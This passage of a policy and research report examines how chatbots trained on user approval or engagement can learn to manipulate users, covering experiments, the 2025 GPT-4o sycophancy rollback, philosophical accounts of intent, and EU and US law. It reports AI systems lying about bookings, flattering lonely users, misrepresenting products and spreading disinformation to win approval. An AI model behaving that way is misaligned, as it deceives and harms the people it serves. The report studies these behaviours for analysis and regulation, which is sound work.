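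The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit such people if they exist, but it does not show how many there are. The researchers argue that the 2 percent result makes this less of a problem, because only a few real users would need to respond this way. That is fair, although the chatbot would also need enough conversations with those few to learn what distinguishes them. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and others, from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions, where the stakes were lower.

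### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that competition for an audience can reward a chatbot that misleads people, rather than punish it as a company might hope. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

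Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
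| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A shop that used the model could have published that claim without any employee inventing or wanting it.

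The paper's headline figures make the changes look larger than they are. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation amounts to about three more flagged posts in every hundred, and Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

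GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all the simulated audiences, so the researchers also tested some of the sales pitches on real people. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, so training on simulated customers had made the pitches more appealing to people too. But only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches contained a flagged misrepresentation, so the result does not show that people preferred the false ones.

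### What real people reward

Training on approval is more dangerous because people tend to give flattery good ratings, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The researchers first gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

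In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward replies that left people more stubborn. The claim about dependence in the paper's title goes a little further than the evidence, though, because willingness to return after one conversation is only an early sign of dependence.

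People can prefer misleading replies on factual subjects too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which researchers told a chatbot to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. Because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to mislead people, the experiments show that users' approval can favor misleading replies, but they don't test whether training on approval produces such replies. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

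Users can't mark a reply down for manipulation they don't notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed invasions of privacy and obvious commercial bias, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary helpfulness. Some who recognized a manipulative reply preferred it anyway because they found it comforting or entertaining. The study is too small to estimate how common these reactions are.

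### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

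OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Both explanations fit the approval route well, but they are the company's own early assessment, not results from an experiment that tested each change separately.

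Before release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's tests and in an A/B test, which compared it with the old version among a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. Training on user preferences had probably made the sycophancy worse, and the A/B test, which also relied on user preferences, did not catch it.

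OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good.

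*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and found that many believed OpenAI had deliberately made the chatbot agreeable to keep people using it. Users named training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05 percent of the discussion. OpenAI's account describes a careless decision rather than a plan to exploit anyone, although the company did decide to reward what users liked.

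### How much covert influence changes people

A model may often use manipulative tactics without changing what people believe or do, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the frequency of these tactics and their effects separately. Williams and colleagues, like El and Zou, mainly measured how often harmful behaviour occurred. The best evidence on the effects of covert influence in everyday use is much less alarming than these findings.

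For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot received secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

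Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 1-point change was not statistically significant.

The covert effect was smaller partly because many people in that group never saw basic income mentioned. Only a third had seen any mention of it after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40 percent never encountered the subject. But even if the whole covert effect came from the other 60 percent, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

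Other research with real people also found strong effects from open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly, which need not involve manipulation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's persuasiveness in such studies has not carried over to the real world, and the eight-week experiment supports that view.

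The study by Velez and colleagues is weaker evidence about emergent manipulation, because they gave their chatbot fixed instructions and did not train it on what changed people's minds. They also chose a subject that users seldom raised. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with chatbots, some of which had instructions to present it favourably. The favourable chatbots moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. A chatbot that learns to keep lonely people talking does not depend on users raising a political subject, because it can flatter them or discourage them from leaving in any conversation.

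An average can also hide harm to a few people. If covert persuasion had moved 2 percent of participants by 1.7 standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average would still have been 0.034. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but a company with a chatbot trained on approval would need to check for it. Outside researchers may have little chance to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that studying a recommender system in use generally requires its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings could damage their reputation.

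## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Anyone who wants to forbid manipulation, or blame a company for it, needs a definition, although a researcher can count a chatbot's lies and flattery without one. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can manipulate without meaning to. They were mostly thinking of everyday life. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observed that even people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate their friends and loved ones.

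### Manipulation and other kinds of influence

Suppose a subscriber tells the chatbot she wants to cancel. It could point out that a cheaper plan would suit her, or offer her a free month. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, would count both as persuasion, because they appeal openly to her judgement and leave the decision to her. If the chatbot threatened to publish her private conversations, it would be coercing her, since staying would be her only acceptable option. She would still understand her situation and could explain afterwards why she stayed.

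In their view, manipulation is hidden influence. It steers a decision in a way that the person doesn't notice, or that defeats assumptions she can normally rely on. Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, is nearly always a form of it. The chatbot might falsely tell the subscriber that the deadline for cancelling has passed. But true statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

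A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably affects what people choose, without removing any option or changing its cost much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. An influence can be open in their sense even if few people could explain the psychology behind it. Smokers, for example, understand roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. But they could rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there so that people would drink instead.

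Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and has acted on a bad reason. These two options do not seem to account for every case. A lonely user who stays because the chatbot openly begged her to has not faced anything like a threat, but the begging worked on her guilt rather than her judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Noggle in 2026) describes several philosophers who allow manipulation to be either trickery or pressure, and others who doubt that any definition covers every case.

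### What the manipulator must have in mind

Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation requires someone to hide the influence intentionally. People expect some causes of their choices to lie outside their awareness, so an influence hidden by accident doesn't make them feel like somebody's puppet. But they don't expect other people to meddle secretly in their decisions.

This is a good reason to exclude the weather, which affects people's moods without anyone planning it, but a weaker reason to exclude a chatbot that has learned which users give in to flattery, because users don't expect that either. Susser and colleagues also hold that nobody has been manipulated unless the influence affected their decision, which can be hard or impossible to establish. They therefore concentrate on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.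 That standard depends on what someone should have foreseen, but the foreseeable result must still be manipulation in their strict sense.

Krook's definition of manipulation in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also requires an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive, and some way of denying the manipulation. The incentive may come from another person or system, such as a company that profits when users stay engaged. Krook's main example is a Belgian man who, according to press reports, died by suicide in 2023 after a chatbot had reinforced his despair for six weeks. Krook calls the case almost a textbook example of AI manipulation, but accepts that it may be impossible to prove criminal intent in an AI system. The case therefore fits the incentive requirement better than the intention requirement.

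According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what she wants, plus "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The manipulator need not even be aware of this aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny wanting that. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds.

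Baron's account fits a company that wants people to stay subscribed and doesn't care how its chatbot persuades them. Michael Klenk's account fits emergent manipulation even better. He treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator disregards whether their method shows the other person any real reason to do what the manipulator wants. A company that rewarded its chatbot for winning users' approval and never asked how it did so could fit this description, even if nobody there had noticed a risk.

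Other philosophers start from what happens to the person influenced. One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated picture of subliminal advertising, but a looser reading would include dressing well for a job interview, which creates an impression without giving much evidence for it. Many such accounts also require intention. Massimo Renzo, for instance, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons.

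Kenton and others leave intention out of their definition of manipulation by language models. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, the person's response must benefit the system, and the signs of manipulation are bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or repercussions for the person. Kenton and others acknowledge that their definition is broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on readers' emotions.

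### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features, or axes, that a definition of manipulation by AI systems can include or omit, and explain why each is hard to measure. They don't choose between the definitions above.

An investigator looking for an incentive to influence people has to examine the training data as well as the stated objective, because a model may have learned manipulation from the text it imitates. The absence of an incentive would not rule out manipulation, since a program with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

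Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use the word to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, and state that it implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not excuse its designers. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users whether they are aware of this, but users may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what users would have to know to count as aware. Someone may know that she is talking to a chatbot but not that the company trained it on approval, or she may know both but not notice that it is flattering her.

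Showing harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Comparing a person with her earlier self doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. For a video feed, the alternative might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none. Each comparison gives a different answer, and someone must still decide which changes are bad. Asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on the platform avoids some of these problems, but the company may profit from ignoring their answers.

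### Inferring intention from behaviour

A chatbot's own account of its reasons is poor evidence of intention. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, and it nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. Several researchers have instead proposed tests based on what a system does and what it could have done.

Ashton works from criminal law and proposes that a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

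- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that was less likely to cause it.

The approval-trained chatbot could have replied candidly, which would have been less likely to flatter. It can often tell from the user's next message whether its flattery pleased her. It may not explicitly predict that effect, but Ashton thinks that systems trained by reward plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect carry information about later states. On this test, the chatbot probably intends to please the user by flattering her, but it may be unable to tell whether she is seeing less of her friends.

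The last condition is very wide, because almost every action has an alternative less likely to cause a given side effect. Under it, a delivery van that sets out on its round would count as directly intending to wear down its tyres. Ashton recognizes the related problem that a self-driving car avoiding every bad outcome might never leave the garage. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead requires the system to desire the result, so side effects do not count as intended.

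In criminal law, a person who is practically certain that an act will have a side effect causes that effect knowingly. Lawyers also call this oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines it formally, without requiring knowledge of the system's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. This category may not cover much of what the chatbot does. In the earlier calculation, manipulation was advantageous whenever a user had more than about a 9 percent chance of being susceptible, and at that level harm to any particular user is far from certain.

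*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a more exact test for an agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility. The agent intended to affect a result if some alternative action would have been at least as good had that result been fixed as it would be after the chosen action. Sometimes an alternative becomes at least as good only when several results are fixed together. The agent then intended to affect all of them, provided that fixing a smaller part of the group would not have been enough.

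Suppose the chatbot tells a lonely user that it understands her better than anyone, and suggests skipping dinner with friends. This reply has a 0.95 chance of a thumbs-up today. Tomorrow the chance is 0.90, because she is lonelier after missing dinner. With a candid reply, the chance would be 0.40 today and 0.50 tomorrow. If the company trains the chatbot on both days' ratings, the expected total is 1.85 thumbs-ups for the first reply and 0.90 for the candid one.

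| Held fixed as after the manipulative reply | Candid reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| She feels understood | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| She skips dinner | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Both | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The manipulative reply loses its advantage only when both her feeling and the skipped dinner are held fixed, so the chatbot intends both. If the company had trained it only on today's rating, holding her feeling fixed would have been enough to remove the advantage, and the skipped dinner would have been an unintended side effect. The chatbot can therefore say the same words to the same user with different intentions, depending on how the company trained it.

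The verdict also depends on how the investigator models the situation. The table treats the flattery and the suggestion as working separately. If feeling understood was what led her to skip dinner, holding that feeling constant would also settle whether she skipped it. The skipped dinner would then no longer count as intended under the test, even though it still earned reward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same difficulty with a student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to. In their simplest model, she studies intending to get the grades but not the job. They accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

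Carroll and colleagues point out that investigators rarely have the utility function and picture of the world that such tests require, least of all for language models. Drawing on work by Kenton and others, they suggest that researchers instead change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, their booking chatbot moved from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them. Further training produced this apparent adaptation, so it is weak evidence that the finished chatbot was planning anything.

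### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers in the following cases. In each, the company wanted only approval, learning or engagement.

| Case | Intended hidden influence | Aim plus recklessness | Effect on the person's reasoning | All four axes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, trying replies at random, plays on one user's loneliness | No | Only if the company recklessly let it experiment on users | Yes | No, because intent is missing |
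| A chatbot regularly does so because it earns approval | Only if the chatbot's own planning counts | Yes, if the company ignored the risk | Yes | Yes |
| A maths program changes a learner's beliefs, as she asked | No | No | No | No |
| A video feed makes its users' tastes more predictable | Only if the feed's own planning counts | Yes, if the company ignored the risk | Unclear | Depends on whether the change is harmful |
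| A user recognizes a chatbot's flattery and enjoys it | No | Possibly | Yes, if she comes to believe it | No, because it is not covert |

The best argument for including intent is the case of a system that makes a manipulative remark by chance. Carroll and colleagues think a definition is too lax if it covers something a system did once while exploring, and Ashton likewise doubts that an exploring system intends the results of its actions. A chance remark may hurt the user as badly as a habitual one, but the company has no pattern to find and correct. An investigator could not tell chance from habit by reading one conversation. She would have to repeat it many times and check whether the remark became more common after training on approval or among lonely users.

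Influence alone cannot be the test for manipulation, because a maths program that chooses exercises to improve a learner's understanding is useless unless it changes what she believes. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative, to avoid arguments about harm. The learner agreed only to learn algebra, so her consent would not cover the program if it also learned to make her anxious about missing a day.

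The feed is the most difficult case. Predictable users are easier to keep engaged, so a feed may do better if it narrows their tastes. Nobody has told these users anything false, and a person who now watches only cookery videos isn't mistaken about liking them. The best reason for calling this manipulation is that users assume the feed follows their tastes and don't have grounds to suspect that it is shaping those tastes. Whether it has harmed them depends on which other feed it is compared with, and reasonable people would choose different ones.

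Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it has been persuaded, not manipulated. That may be true of a user who enjoys compliments but discounts them. But in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel became less willing to apologize. A user can recognize flattery without knowing that it has this effect, so accepting the compliments does not mean she has accepted the effect.

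### The argument from missing intention

Someone defending the chatbot company could argue as follows:

1. An influence is manipulation only if someone intends it.
2. Nobody at the company intended the chatbot to play on users' loneliness.
3. The chatbot cannot intend anything.
4. Therefore, no manipulation took place.

Susser and colleagues would accept that manipulation requires an intention, but Baron's and Manne's examples suggest that it doesn't require a conscious plan. Baron could accept that the company never intended the chatbot to play on loneliness and still call the company manipulative, because it aimed to win users' approval and may have been reckless about how it did so.

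A chatbot cannot intend anything if intention requires conscious thought and chatbots have none. But it can have an intention in the less demanding sense defined by Ashton and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, since it can select a reply because of its effect on the user. Susser and colleagues, however, require an intention to keep the influence hidden. The chatbot that lied about bookings comes close to meeting this requirement, because its lies earned approval only while customers did not notice them. A chatbot that flatters users who enjoy flattery does not come as close, because it gains nothing by hiding the flattery.

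Even if a defender is right about every premise, the argument shows only that "manipulation" is the wrong word. Philosophers have suggested other terms, such as "manipulation-like" influence, or using "manipulation" in a looser sense for machines. Under any of these terms, the customer whose flight the chatbot never booked still arrives at the airport without a ticket. Sophie Gibert argues that even ordinary manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is right, the customer can complain without showing that the chatbot manipulated her, and the company may still have to answer for her loss.

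Calling someone manipulative usually criticizes their character or motives, and a company that made an honest mistake may not deserve that blame. But the law need not follow ordinary usage. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation, which gives traders a false picture of supply and demand, must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

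## Rules that prohibit manipulation by its effect

A legislature can avoid disputes about intent by prohibiting conduct that distorts people's decisions, whatever the person responsible wanted. The European Union has done this for AI systems and, since 2005, for selling to consumers in general. US consumer law also prohibits misleading practices without requiring proof of intent. Fault still matters under these rules, though, because authorities consider foreseeability, awareness and precautions when they apply them.

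### The manipulation ban in the EU AI Act

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, has applied since February 2025 to both the firms that supply AI systems and those that use them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from the same month, divide the ban into elements, all of which an authority must prove. The table applies these elements to the chatbot that learned from approval ratings to flatter lonely users.

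| Element | What an authority must show | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. | Telling a user that nobody else understands her is probably manipulative and may be deceptive. |
| Objective or effect | Distorting behaviour is the aim of the technique, or its effect. | The effect is enough. |
| Material distortion | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have. | She skips dinner with friends and renews her subscription. |
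| Significant harm | The decision seriously harms someone's health or finances, or is reasonably likely to. | Lasting isolation could qualify. One unwanted monthly fee probably would not. |
| Causal link | The technique plausibly led to the decision, and the decision to the harm. | This gets harder to show as months pass and other things happen in her life. |

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the European Parliament's amendments led to the wider wording that includes "effect". An authority can act even if the effect has not happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence that the system is capable of distorting decisions and likely to cause significant harm.

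Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. Under this test, the prohibition might not cover the chatbot if it manipulated only 2 percent of its users and treated the rest well. But the European Commission accepts that this test may be wrong when manipulation is personalized, and would let an authority examine the effect on particular individuals instead.

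### Techniques that no person chose

Under the ban, the distortion can be a mere effect, but a manipulative technique has to be "purposefully" manipulative. The chatbot company could argue that its technique was not purposeful, because the system picked up flattery from users' ratings and no person chose it.

The European Commission rejects this argument. It reads "purposefully manipulative" as covering techniques that objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and says the ban includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". For example, a system may learn manipulation from its training data (the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this), or it may learn to exploit the human feedback used to train it. The approval-trained chatbot fits the feedback example almost exactly.

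Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the supplier has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental". The term probably covers a stray remark that the system has no tendency to repeat, but probably not flattery that the system produces regularly because of its training.

The Commission's reading seems the better one, but a court might not accept it. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that its guidelines are non-binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word. A defendant could argue that "purposefully" adds very little if a technique that no person chose can qualify. It could also quote the guidelines, which call for a narrow interpretation because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million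 or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Parliament's addition of "effect" would achieve little if somebody always had to choose the technique on purpose, since people who deliberately manipulate others nearly always want to change those people's behaviour.

An authority could avoid the problem by proving deception. The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers false or misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people. This category would include the chatbot that learned to announce bookings it had never made. However, a missed holiday flight may not be significant harm, so the ban might not apply even to this chatbot, the clearest example of a prohibited technique. The ban generally does not cover ordinary hallucinations, meaning false statements a model produces by error, if the supplier has warned users, built in safeguards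 and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health care.

### Foreseeable harm and outside causes

EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the rules and guide their interpretation. According to *Recital 29*, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from factors external to the system and outside the provider's control, "namely factors that may not be reasonably foreseeable". This is strange because the rule itself does not require intention. The European Commission's 2021 draft did require it and had a very similar sentence, which the negotiators seem to have kept when they changed the rule. The recital also states that the provider need not have intended significant harm.

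The guidelines' example of an external factor is someone who becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the provider could not have known about. A company cannot treat what its model learns in training as an external factor, because it chose the reward and ran the training. A user's loneliness begins outside the system, but a chatbot's maker can foresee that lonely people will use the chatbot and can test how it responds to them.

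In assessing the causal link, the European Commission also considers it particularly relevant whether the supplier could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits, which instead pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The chatbot would be unlawful even though its supplier did not intend this, because it can seriously harm certain users and the supplier has not taken appropriate precautions.

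On this reading, the ban sets a standard of fault close to negligence. A company that had tested its chatbot on lonely users, corrected the reward and followed up complaints would have a good defence even if a user later came to harm. But the article itself is stricter, because it covers a system that "causes" significant harm and does not mention precautions. A court could therefore hold a careful company in breach.

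Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, because each conversation may seem insignificant while a user's mental health declines over months. The law covers such cases in principle, since the recital includes harm that accumulates over time and the guidelines describe a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. Krook's objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because an authority would need months of conversations and some idea of how the user would have fared without them. Krook also cites evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI can deepen users' trust in it. If so, such labelling, which the Commission recommends as a precaution, could make some people easier to manipulate.

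### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm, but an authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

Loneliness does not qualify as a specific social situation because anyone may experience it, as the European Commission points out. Only Article 5(1)(a) protects a lonely adult. If the user were fourteen, the same replies might breach Article 5(1)(b). The Commission's guidelines give the example of a human-like system that encourages unhealthy emotional attachment in children.

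The guidelines are less consistent about whether exploitation requires fault. They define it as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability, which suggests that nobody has to know about it. But they also say that a system whose biased training data happens to disadvantage poor people does not automatically exploit them. If the supplier knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, but fails to correct it, the supplier is exploiting them and the system can become prohibited.

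### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision against a system for manipulation under either provision. The first enforcement test of the AI rules instead concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

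The EU has added two prohibitions to Article 5 through an amending regulation published in July 2026, and they apply from 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider lacks reasonable and adequate safety measures.

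This would be a clearer way to write a ban on emergent manipulation. It avoids the word "purposefully", and an investigator can check whether an outcome is reproducible. If a chatbot discouraged simulated lonely users from seeing their friends in 300 of 1,000 test conversations, the company could hardly call the behaviour incidental. The remaining question would be whether its precautions were adequate.

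### European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers businesses selling to consumers, whether or not they use AI. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also prohibits misleading practices, which give false information or leave out important facts, and aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. Either kind is prohibited only if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision", such as buying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise have made. A blacklist names practices that are always unfair.

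The directive requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof that the trader was careless or intended it, or that anyone lost money. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a departing customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer and the company had not meant to mislead him. A chatbot's false statement to a single traveller that her flight is booked looks very similar. The directive has no threshold of significant harm, so it would cover the missed flight that might fall outside the AI Act.

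The lonely subscriber's case is less simple. An authority normally considers a practice's effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, although the Court accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. It can instead consider an average member of a vulnerable group, but only if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on that group. It can also consider, when deciding whether a practice is aggressive, whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware". If the chatbot has detected the subscriber's loneliness from her messages but no employee has read them, it is unclear whether the trader is aware of it.

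On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could itself fine firms up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The blacklist would gain a section on deceptive design, which the Commission could extend without new legislation.

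Two other changes would help the lonely subscriber. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, and recognizes that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. An authority could then act against a chatbot that manipulated people into staying online, even if they bought nothing. The proposal also deals with addictive design, a term that had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

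Traders would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen such practices. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal still leaves users with too much responsibility for dealing with manipulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal also omits a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which had been part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment.

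Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only a year after entering into force, so the 2005 directive remains the law. It would help if the negotiators settled whether a sentence that a chatbot composes for one user is part of how a trader "operates" an interface. The word seems broad enough to cover this, but the rule mainly targets the design of screens and menus.

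### Deception and unfairness in US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against Amazon's Project Nessie, also protects consumers from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The tests for these consumer cases do not include intent.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The booking chatbot plainly meets the test. Flattery is a harder case, because a reasonable user may not take "nobody understands you as I do" literally.

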